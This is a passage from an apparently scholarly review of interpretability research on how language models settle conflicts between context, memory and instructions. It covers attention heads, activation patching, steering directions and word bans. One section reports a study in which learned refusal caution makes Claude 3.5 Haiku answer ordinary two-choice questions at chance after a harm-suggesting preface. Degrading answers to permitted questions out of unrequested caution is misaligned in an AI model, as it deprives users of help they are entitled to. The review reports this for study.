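and otherwise the context answer. Here C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how much it then raises the score of the copied word and of the stored fact. For example, if C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 3, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 8.2, so the memory answer wins. Raising C₃ from 1 to 1.2 makes the left side about 8.9 and reverses the result.

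The second head computes both contributions, and the larger one determines the answer, so no third component chooses between them. Ablating the second head would remove both contributions. Ablating the first head, which supplies the information needed for copying, would leave the second as a pure memory head. A researcher who tested the two heads separately, on a prompt where the copying contribution was larger, would have called both of them context heads.

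The model is far simpler than any real language model, so it shows only that training can produce a shared head. But it may help explain the role-switching in Gemma. A persuasive paragraph could change how much a head attends to each source, and so which answer the head promotes, without changing its weights.

Behaviour in larger models also varies with the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memory answer when a plain question followed the false statement, but did so 95% of the time when "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, replaced the question. Inserting a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8b's share of context answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the share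 in many other models. A head that looks decisive with one template may therefore matter much less with another.

### Conflicts that do not pit context against memory

Two studies from 2026 found opposing heads even when both answers came from the same source. If the main division in the network were between context and memory, these heads should be less prominent in such cases.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models worked arithmetic problems with an unknown operator. The models had to infer the rule (for instance, addition) and apply it to a new problem. One example followed a different rule, such as multiplication, and the rest were correct. A single bad example lowered accuracy by up to 58 percentage points. In 81% of the cases where the bad example turned Qwen3-4B's right answer into a wrong one, the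 model had used its rule.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the rule from the residual stream. The classifiers detected both rules in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed neither as a likely output until late in the network. The model seems to hold two candidate answers until something selects one, though decoding alone cannot show that the model uses both.

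To test what the model does use, the researchers identified two sets of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain examples and change their output sharply when those examples are wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, are those whose support for the right rule drops most when a bad example appears. Ablating five to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy by up to about 11% in relative terms, though by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the vulnerability heads also changed how far the susceptible heads favoured the wrong rule, which shows that the two sets are linked.

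Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts between two memorised facts. They trained four models further on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two versions of the biography disagreed on one point, such as which university the person had attended. For each conflict, they listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer and discarded any that contributed strongly to both. In GPT-2 XL, this left an average of 13.4 heads per conflict for invented people and 10.6 for real people and events. In Qwen3-4B, the averages were 7.3 and 5.3. Some heads therefore contribute strongly to only one of the competing facts, but all four models had fewer of them for real subjects.

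Pham and colleagues also looked for a set of heads that resolves conflicts in general. The best candidates were heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Replacing their outputs with those of a model trained on only one version of each fact changed the answer in just 3% to 29% of real-world cases, depending on the model. They suggest that each fact has its own circuit and that the strongest signal determines the answer, but they describe their search as coarse and do not rule out a shared mechanism.

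### Opposing components, but not yet two processes

There is strong evidence that components conflict in small models. Two teams found the same opposing heads in GPT-2 small, and changing those heads changed the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B also has opposing components, but the opposition is weaker and more widely spread, which makes it harder to manipulate.

The evidence is limited to models that are small by current standards. The largest model in which any of these researchers manipulated individual heads has 13 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to models of up to 32 billion, but that method does not isolate heads. Researchers have only behavioural results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models. Most of the models whose heads were studied had not been trained to follow instructions. Such training could strengthen the heads that follow the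 context, or create a quite different mechanism.

It is harder to show that separate processes compete. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small lower "Google" without computing "Apple", so whatever produces "Apple" must be somewhere else. The heads in Gemma don't let researchers control context and memory separately. If a head carries information from both, or switches which one it favors when an earlier head is altered, removing it doesn't turn off just one process. Backup components may also hide part of an ablation's effect.

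The attention-blocking experiments of Jin and colleagues are the best reason to think that there may be two processes. Blocking a route from the country's name and blocking a route from the false capital had opposite effects on the answer. The two processes could share many heads, in which case sorting heads into two groups would be the wrong way to find them. To establish that there are two processes, researchers would need to show that they can change one source's answer while leaving the other's intact, and to identify what determines which answer the model gives. That could be simple addition of scores, as in Li and colleagues' model, or it could be a controller, perhaps a single direction in the residual stream.

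## Is there an internal switch between the context and memory?

A model might arrive at the context answer or the memory answer simply by adding up scores, or a controller might select one of them.

To establish that a model has an internal switch, researchers must show that some internal state differs between prompts with different instructions. They must also show that changing this state directly, without changing the prompt, makes the model answer from memory instead of the context, or the reverse.

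### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which the prompt instructs the model to answer either from the context or from memory. In one example, the prompt states that the capital of France is London and asks for the capital of France. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the instruction. With "Only listen to the context", the right answer is London, and with "Ignore the context", it is Paris.

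The researchers measured pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers both versions correctly. A model that always follows the context therefore scores zero. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of the task raised its pair accuracy to 95%.

A model that succeeds, they reasoned, must carry out at least three steps: extract an answer from memory, extract an answer from the context, and choose between them. To find where each step happens, they used activation patching with four kinds of prompt pair:

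| Activations copied from | Copied into | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the context" (Paris) | "Only listen to the context" (London) | Where the model uses the instruction |
| "Only listen to the context" (London) | "Ignore the context" (Paris) | The same, in the other direction |
| "Ignore", question about France (Paris) | "Ignore", question about Italy (Rome) | Where the memory answer arrives |
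| "Only listen", context gives London | "Only listen", context gives Rome | Where the context answer arrives |

They patched only the attention heads' output at the last position of the prompt. Trying every combination of the model's 32 layers would have taken over four billion tests, so they started from the first layer and patched more and more layers until the copied run's answer became highly probable somewhere in the network. They then dropped any early layers that were not needed for the effect. If a later layer suppressed the answer, they patched that layer too.

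Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the effect of the instruction in both directions. The memory answer appeared mainly in layers 13 to 18, with some contribution from layer 24, and the context answer appeared mainly from layer 24 onwards.

When the researchers copied the activations from layers 12 to 16 of the "only listen" run, the model answered "London", but "London" did not become probable until after layer 24. The copied activations therefore seem to have carried the choice of source, not the answer itself. The opposite patch is harder to interpret because the layers that carry the instruction overlap with those that bring in "Paris".

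### One number in layer 16

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream that encoded the choice between context and memory. They split the vector at the last position after layer 16 into its component along a candidate direction and the remainder. They swapped only that component between the two versions of a prompt, and adjusted the direction until each version produced the other's answer. The method builds on distributed alignment search, a technique for matching parts of a network to variables in a simpler causal model.

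With the direction in hand, they could set the amount themselves:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · u) × u + c × u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and c is the chosen setting. For example, if the vector is (3, 5) and u is (1, 0), setting c to −6 changes only the first number, giving (−6, 5).

The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for the context answer and −6 for the memory answer. The fine-tuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions and no intervention. The same two settings worked for questions with many different answers, so c must have affected which answer the rest of the network used, rather than containing an answer such as "Paris" or "London".

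The same direction also worked in models not fine-tuned on the task. With it, the ordinary instruct model reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which had no instruction training, scored 0% when given only the question, but did better than the steered fine-tuned model when the prompt included ten worked examples. The direction worked poorly in the base model after fine-tuning on the task. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar directions of their own.

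So fine-tuning probably did not create the switch from nothing. The written instruction also affects it, at least in models that can do the task. Across versions of Llama, the gap between the switch's average values for "ignore" and "only listen" prompts correlated strongly with pair accuracy (0.908). In the models that failed, the value was much the same under both instructions. This suggests that an instruction can be overridden without being outweighed, because it never moves the switch.

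But the task is narrower than instruction override. The switch selects between an answer from the context and one from memory, while a ban on the word "Paris" does not provide an alternative answer. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction influences instruction-following more generally. They also found that models gave the context answer more reliably when they could copy it than when they had to infer it from the context.

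### Does the unedited model use such a direction?

Researchers can sometimes push a model into a behaviour along a direction that it does not normally use for that purpose. For example, in *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) prompted three models with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". A direction trained to swap "dog" and "cat" worked perfectly on new prompts with those two words, but had almost no effect when the answers were a different pair of words, so it was not a general switch between the two branches of a rule. They did find a state in the middle layers that recorded whether the condition held, and changing it changed the answer according to the rule in the prompt.

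Minder and colleagues' direction does better on this kind of test. They trained it on facts from Wikipedia, and it also worked on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic with redefined numbers, so it is not tied to one pair of words. Still, they chose the settings of 6 and −6 because those values worked well, and strong artificial settings may have more influence than naturally occurring values.

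Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, used natural values instead. Their prompts varied how authoritative a false claim sounded, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They estimated an authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction could not simply encode whether context or memory had won a conflict. They then swapped only the values along that direction, at eight layers, between matched pairs of prompts with the same false claim.

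The exchange reportedly closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. However, this measure adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. On average, each swap closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap, respectively. Random directions had almost no effect. The models seem to use these values when choosing a source, but most of the effect of authority must come through other mechanisms.

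The directions were also fairly specific to a task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap by the same measure, while one learned from colour questions closed only 9%. In a test on facts about states and countries, authority could be read almost perfectly from the activations, yet changing it at any single layer barely affected the answers. These results make a single universal switch less likely, although Shih and colleagues varied how credible a claim was, not which source the model was told to use.

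### Steering with many small features

A different method leads to nearly the same layers. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had memorised and sorted the results by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. They then selected the features whose activity best predicted that choice. To steer a model towards memory, they subtracted the features associated with answers from the passage and added those associated with answers from memory.

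Editing layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B can steer its answers towards memory or towards the context. On NQSwap, a set of questions paired with altered passages, steering towards memory raised the share of memory answers from 27% to 48%, and steering towards the context raised context answers from 43% to 78%. Across three models and two datasets, steering towards memory never produced more than 48% memory answers, while steering towards the context always produced at least 69% context answers.

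Zhao and colleagues chose these features by their association with the outcome, so the features could belong to a switch or could reflect how strongly each source supports its answer. Removing the features for one source without adding any for the other reduced accuracy to zero for both answers. If the context answer had only been outscoring a second-place memory answer, removing the context answer's support should have made the model give the memory answer. The result fits a switch that must be set to one source or the other, although the edit may just have damaged the activations.

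Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that the original method edits many unnecessary features. Some single features worked better than the whole set. In Gemma-2-9B, eight features spread over several layers worked better still, which suggests the model selects a source gradually. This is compatible with a single direction in layer 16 of Llama, because earlier layers' contributions accumulate in the residual stream.

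### When two instructions conflict

Chat models usually receive a system message from the developer before the user's message, and they are supposed to follow the system message if the two conflict. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studies such conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one prompt, the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Other prompts put both demands in the user's message and attribute them to people of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or to a majority and a minority.

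Zeng trained simple classifiers on the model's activations from before it had produced a word, to predict whether the response would follow the first demand, the second or neither. The classifiers did well from about layer 10, scoring above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used quite different directions for system–user conflicts than for conflicts over social standing, so they were not detecting one general signal for whom to obey.

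The wording of the two demands pushed the first token's score in opposite directions in about 26% of system–user conflicts, though the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%. When a majority supported one demand, this happened in 16% of cases, and the model usually followed the majority.

Zeng tested whether the system message could have as much influence as a majority by subtracting the average activation for system–user prompts from the average for majority prompts and adding the resulting vector to new system–user prompts. When the system message asked for fewer than five words and the user for at least 30, answers became shorter as the vector became stronger. But they also became shorter when the two demands were swapped. In a similar test with the vector added, the word "like" appeared 20 times when the system message asked for at least ten uses, and 339 times when it asked for fewer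 than two.

Zeng concludes that steering increases compliance with instructions, whoever gives them, and that even a random vector can do this. The evidence is weak, partly because it comes from only a few examples. Also, when one party asks for a short answer and the other for a long one, almost any change in length brings the answer closer to what one of them asked for. At the highest steering strength, the output included "I is a fascinating city known at the West", which looks more like garbled text than compliance with an instruction.

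The experiment also did not test whether the classifiers' signal controls the model's decision. The steering vector represented the difference between two kinds of prompt, not the difference between obeying the system and obeying the user. Zeng therefore showed only that the signal predicts the decision.

### Controller or intermediate variable?

The direction in layer 16 of Llama is the strongest candidate for a controller. Instructions change its value, and changing its value by hand changes whether the model answers from the context or from memory. On the competition view, process conflict needs a state that determines which answer the model uses, and this direction is that state.

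These results are all compatible with the single-distribution view. To predict the next word after "Ignore the context", a good predictor has to work out whether the answer is likely to come from the context or from memory. It could then mix the two sources' predictions, as a pointer-generator network does, with the direction setting the weight on each. The direction would be an intermediate variable in computing a single distribution, like the representation of which language the text is in.

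This reply is right that the switch is part of the computation, but an intermediate variable can also be a controller, like the switch in a pointer-generator network. So Minder and colleagues' result counts against the claim that these models have no controller.

The result does not show that a separate process enforces the instruction. If the model answers "Paris" when the switch is set to "memory", it is following the switch, not overriding it. The result also does not show that two finished answers are ever present at the same position. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 loads whichever answer the earlier setting selects. If so, the unselected answer may never reach the last position, even if the network has computed it elsewhere.

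### Setting the switch halfway

Selection by a switch and a contest settled by strength can look identical when researchers test only the two extreme settings, as Minder and colleagues did. In a pure case of selection, the setting alone determines the source, however well the model knows the fact. In a contest, the setting only adds support to one side:

log-odds of the context answer = C − M + k

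C is the strength of the context answer, M is the strength of the memory answer, and k is how far the setting shifts the balance toward the context answer. Suppose C is 5, and M is 2 for an obscure fact and 8 for a famous one. Suppose also that k is 8 at the context end, 0 halfway and −8 at the memory end. The table shows the probability of the context answer, assuming each source gives its own answer a probability of 1.

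| Setting | All-or-nothing switch | Graded switch | Contest, obscure fact | Contest, famous fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context end | 100% | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Halfway | 0% or 100%, the same for both facts | 50% for both facts | 95% | 5% |
| Memory end | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

The accounts differ only in the middle row, and researchers would have to examine it fact by fact, because the contest and the graded switch both average 50% when there are equal numbers of obscure and famous facts. Shih and colleagues varied the strength of their steering, and at one setting Qwen followed the context on 76% of low-authority prompts. We can't tell from that average whether the remaining prompts contained better-known facts.

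A sudden change of answer would not establish that a model has an internal switch. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models steering as a change in the prior odds of a behaviour, to which examples in the prompt add evidence. The two add up in log-odds, so a small change in either can reverse the model's behaviour when the odds are near even. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities on held-out data, and with stronger steering, the model needed fewer examples before its behaviour changed. An all-or-nothing switch would not allow this trade-off, but the experiments did not test the choice between context and memory.

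Whether the change looks like an on/off switch also depends on what is varied. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing the strength of an intervention changed the model's internal state almost at once and then had little further effect, while increasing the number of layers steered changed it smoothly.

Some behavioural evidence favours a contest between context and memory over a switch. Pythia answered from memory more often for countries that were common in its training data, and GPT-5.2 was much less likely to follow an instruction to use memory when the false passage was plausible. But a pure switch could produce the same pattern if familiarity and plausibility affected its setting. To rule that out, researchers would have to hold the setting fixed at several intermediate values and vary how familiar each fact is to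 the model. If the answers still depended on familiarity, the setting would be biasing a contest, much as the task-demand units do in network models of the Stroop task, a psychological test of naming ink colours.

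## What do the internals show when an explicit instruction fails?

The switch in layer 16 of Llama selects between two sources of an answer, but bans and redefinitions don't require the model to choose a source. Researchers who have looked inside models to find out why these instructions fail often describe their results as pressure, interference or competition. These words can suggest more than the experiments measured.

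### Banning a word

Rana tested how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba, responds to instructions not to use a particular word. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural single-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". To check this, Rana kept only the prompts for which another language model gave the intended word without having seen it. Qwen answered every prompt with and without an added instruction such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer".

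Rana's main quantity, P₀, is the probability that the answer begins with the target word when there is no ban. It includes variants such as "Paris" and "paris" but excludes longer words such as "Parisian". When P₀ was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of samples. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. The curve that best fits all 40,000 samples is

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

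which gives about 5% for P₀ = 0, 17% for P₀ = 0.5 and 45% for P₀ = 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it. Even in the highest group, the ban worked more often than it failed, although the model would otherwise have given the word at least 80% of the time.

P₀, which Rana calls "semantic pressure", is the model's probability of answering "Paris" without the ban, not a force measured inside the network. The curve relates P₀ to how often the model answers "Paris" with the ban. The single-distribution view also predicts this relation, because a very common answer can stay probable despite evidence against it, as with McCoy and colleagues' ciphers.

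### Bans that work and bans that fail

For the internal comparison, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer under greedy decoding contained the banned word. This gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The table covers only prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, so the model strongly favoured the word in both groups before the ban.

| Measurement | Ban fails | Ban works |
|---|---|---|
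| Drop in the word's probability due to the ban | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Attention to the word where the ban names it | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Probability of the word's first token, no ban | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the word's first token, with ban | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Last feed-forward layer's contribution to its logit | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Last attention layer's contribution to its logit | −0.8 | −1.2 |

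Part of the gap in the first row follows from the definition of failure. Greedy decoding picks "Paris" only if it is still the most probable token after the ban. A prompt on which the ban lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.6 therefore counts as a failure, while one on which it falls to 0.05 would almost never count.

The same problem affects a more surprising result. In failures on prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. A word that starts below 0.2 can rarely become the most probable answer without such a rise, so this result mostly follows from the definition of failure, although Rana says it doesn't. But the definition doesn't guarantee that any such failures would occur, and Rana found 62 among 1,004 prompts. In these cases, naming the forbidden word seems to have prompted the model to use it.

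Across all prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance alone doesn't explain why bans fail. These measurements average over all the heads in a layer and could miss a difference confined to a few heads.

Under the logit lens, the banned word has almost no probability in either group up to layer 21, then starts to rise in both at layer 22. When the ban fails, the probability keeps rising through the final layer, but when the ban works, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls. The habitual answer therefore seems to gain support even in many of the cases where the model goes on to obey. The competition view would predict this, though the lens cannot show whether the model uses that support.

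In the last layer, the feed-forward part raised the banned word's score and the attention part lowered it, both when the ban worked and when it failed, so there was component conflict in both groups. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. With it, the feed-forward part raised the word's score by about 2.8 logits less when the ban worked than when it failed, while the attention contributions differed by only 0.4. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the push toward the word is fixed and only the strength of the ban varies. A defender of the single-distribution view could say that the ban changed the computation that produces the banned word, instead of opposing its result.

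### Patching the last layers

Rana also patched 250 prompts, replacing the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. Patching any layer up to 17 had almost no effect. When the model had obeyed the ban, patching layer 25 or earlier raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and patching layer 27 by 0.38.

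The result for layer 27 is less informative than it looks because this is the last layer. Patching it replaces the entire final vector, so the model has to return exactly the distribution it gives without the ban. The 0.38 is therefore the average amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability in those prompts.

After the patch at layer 25, the last position contains no information about the ban, yet the banned word regains at most 0.07 of a possible 0.38. The last two layers must therefore bring in that information from earlier positions and produce most of the ban's effect.

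In failures, the patches lowered the banned word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24, so on average the ban had made the word more likely. The sample exaggerates this effect because Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of P₀. Most failures in the full set have a high P₀, and at high P₀ the ban usually lowers the word's probability a little. Across all 624 failures, the ban raised the probability in 27%, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40%, and lowered it by 0.1 or less in 33%.

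Only the 40% clearly fit the description of habit outweighing a ban. In a third of failures, the output shows little sign that the ban made the word less likely. And where the ban raised the word's probability, both of the "pressures" that Rana describes as competing made "Paris" more likely.

The patches establish that the ban's effect passes through the late layers at the last position. But Rana reports changes in probability, not how often a patch changed the answer. Each patch also replaces everything at that position, so it cannot show that one process produces the habitual answer and a second, separately adjustable process applies the ban.

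Such failures may be much rarer in larger models. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. On a reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the right option on 95.7% of the questions it could normally solve, compared with 4.2% for the largest, with 27 billion. But when told to give twice the correct answer on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion model did.

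### Redefining a word

A model can follow a word's redefinition and still show the influence of the old meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this influence in 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 176 redefined words. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor". "Forest" fits the new meaning, while "hospital" fits the old one.

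In a matched control prompt, a word with only weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both places. The candidate answers are still "forest" and "hospital", so a general preference for either word affects both prompts. Wang calculates, for each prompt,

margin = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and defines interference as the average margin in the control prompts minus the margin in the "doctor" prompt. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The old meaning cost 8.8, but the model did not fail, because "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital".

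Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7. Interference of 2.7 divides the odds in favour of the new meaning by about 15. Average interference was also positive for all four ways of presenting the definition, including a glossary entry and the rules of a game. It was largest for arbitrary redefinitions, such as "doctor" meaning "forest" (4.0), and smallest for antonyms, such as "small" meaning "big" (1.2). In one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the average for antonyms was negative.

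Wang then measured how strongly each model preferred "hospital" to "forest" in a prompt without a redefinition. Except for antonyms, each additional unit of preference, measured as a difference in log-probability, predicted 0.15 to 0.20 more units of interference. For antonyms the slope was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reason is unclear, partly because the antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it.

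These slopes count against a simple version of the competition view. If the association between "doctor" and "hospital" kept its full strength and the definition only added support for "forest", each unit of preference would reduce the margin by up to a full unit. The slopes are much lower, which suggests that the definition also weakens the old association. This comparison is rough because some of the preference reflects how common the two answers are, and the control prompt cancels that part.

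Wang writes of "residual competition" but limits the comparison with the Stroop task to method. Wang also mentions that the same residue could arise if a system combined its prior expectations with the definition, treating the definition as uncertain evidence. Defenders of the single-distribution view can readily adopt this explanation. They might add that human writers who redefine a familiar word sometimes slip back into its ordinary meaning, so a good predictor of their text should assign some probability to that meaning.

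Redefinitions can also lead to plain errors, even in stronger models. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. One prompt redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", to mean "A or B". GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both simplified the expression using the usual meaning. The three models' accuracy on redefined operators and gates was 86%, 86% and 71%, but the test had so few questions of this type that one error made a large difference. Thota and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to suppress learned meanings, but they did not examine the models' internals.

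### Why lowering the habitual answer is not enough

Wang next looked for activations that could restore the lost margin, using only antonyms and the five smallest models. When a prompt says that "small" means "big" and asks for a synonym of "small", the new meaning favours "big" and the old one favours "tiny". Wang copied activations from the control prompt into this prompt at three positions: the word "small" in the definition, the word "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. The score for each patch was

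recovery = (patched margin − original margin) / (control margin − original margin)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the margin equals that of the control.

Patching all three positions gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. Patching only the two occurrences of "small" gave 0.59 to 0.89. The high recovery is not very surprising in the three models where Wang patched at layer 2 or 3, because changing those positions so early is close to replacing "small" with the neutral word in the prompt.

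The most informative test kept the patches for the two occurrences of "small" but took the activation for "big" from a different item, such as one in which "happy" means "sad". Recovery fell in all 142 cases and averaged below zero in every model. The table shows how the two patches changed the logits in three of the models.

| Model | Source of the activation for "big" | New meaning | Habitual answer | Margin |
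|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Different item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same item | −1.4 | −3.1 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Different item | −12.8 | −5.3 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Same item | −7.0 | −11.1 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Different item | −16.5 | −13.7 | −2.8 |

In Gemma, the patch from a different item lowered support for the habitual answer, "tiny", by 6.0, while the patch that worked lowered it by 3.7. If excessive support for "tiny" had been the only problem, the first patch should have worked better. It failed because it lowered support for "big" even more.

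Suppressing the habitual answer helps only if the new answer is suppressed less. Almost any other word satisfies a ban on "Paris", so suppressing "Paris" strongly enough may be sufficient, but a redefinition requires a particular answer, which the network has to supply. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small were similarly limited, since they suppressed "Google" without contributing "Apple".

The test does not show exactly what the network lost. An activation from an item about "sad" usually carries a different new meaning, so the patch might have failed because it brought in the wrong word rather than because it broke the link between "small" and "big". Wang suggests repeating the test with activations from other items that share the same new meaning.

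In most cases, these patches substantially changed the scores of both answers, so they do not show two separately adjustable processes either. The old meaning clearly influences the output after a redefinition, but the single-distribution view can explain this too. On that view, the network combines the definition with everything else it has learned about "small", and the patches change what goes into that one computation.

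### Instructions contradicted by earlier turns

The pattern that overrides an instruction sometimes comes from the conversation rather than from training. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a set way, for example with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 scripted turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU". Average compliance with this kind of instruction, across conversations of different lengths, ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. After three contrary turns, only six of the 13 models still complied more than half the time.

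Compliance was higher when the instruction called for varied text, such as a translation, than when it called for one fixed phrase (43% against 27%). To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models two more tasks. One asked them to sort questions into "science" and "humanities", which requires reading each question but produces one-word answers. Compliance was 43%, close to the 39% for "USA". The other asked them to write a few sentences about a random animal or place, which produces varied answers without requiring them to read the question. Compliance was 57% or 69%, depending on the topic. Varied output therefore seems to matter more than engagement with the question.

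Camassa and Shiller explain the difference as a competition between circuits that copy tokens and more abstract representations of the task. This is a conjecture drawn from other research, because their experiments recorded only outputs. The results also make sense if the model is predicting the rest of a transcript, since 50 replies of "EU" are strong evidence about the next one. Telling the models that the earlier replies were scripted, which should make them weaker evidence, raised compliance in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, compliance fell from 100% to 52%.

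One example looks more like a struggle: after eight scripted replies of "EU", the reasoning model Hermes-4 70B wrote that its answer should be "USA", then answered "EU". But that written conclusion was only part of the text from which the network computed the distribution for its answer. A separate copying process could have raised the probability of "EU", or a single process could have given the conclusion too little weight. In another example, the same model concluded that the user must have wanted what the scripted replies showed, so it may have inferred a different task.

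### Refusal features and answer selection

In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related failure to particular attention heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. This failure comes from caution learned in training rather than from a habitual answer.

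A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the model still represented the right answer. After the harmful statement, however, the heads that usually attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward gave the two options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one. This rules out the idea that these heads select the right letter and a later layer reverses the choice.

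An attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features:

score of an option = (answer needed × correct answer) + (refusal × harm) + other terms

The first term is positive and favours the correct option. The second is negative, and is more negative for an option that the model represents as more harmful. In an invented example, the correct option gets 4 from the first term and −3.5 from the second, while the wrong option gets 1 and −0.5. Both totals are 0.5, so the head no longer distinguishes the options.

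To test this explanation, Goel and colleagues reduced a feature that is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Accuracy returned to 93%. Reducing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well. Reducing a harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, but increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The base model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so later training must have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

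Goel and colleagues describe "two competing mechanisms" acting on the same heads. The description has more support here than in the other studies, because when they weakened one influence, the heads went back to selecting the correct answer, which the network had usually represented throughout. The evidence still falls short of process conflict, because the refusal feature interferes with selecting the correct answer but does not compute a rival one. That interference would explain why accuracy fell to chance and not to zero.

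Later training made the correct letter less probable after a harmful statement, and a single internal feature accounts for most of that change. Someone who holds the single-distribution view could describe the change only as a shift in probability, but that would leave out the feature. The result also shows how Rana's averages over all heads could have hidden an important difference in attention.

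Predicting the outcome of a conflict from a model's activations is much easier than finding a feature that controls it. Zeng's classifiers could already predict the outcome. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that classifiers predicted which of two conflicting instructions would prevail in three models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 (chance is 0.5). But equally accurate classifiers used different directions in the residual stream, so accuracy alone did not show which direction the model uses.

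*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intervention in which researchers added weak belief vectors to the activations to increase a measure of internal conflict. This changed the final answer in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the change, and in 1.4% when the instruction opposed it. The researchers conclude that the model uses the level of conflict to decide whether to defer to the instruction. A simpler explanation may be that an instruction favouring "New York" over "Paris" has already brought the two answers closer in probability, so the same small change to the activations switches the answer more often.

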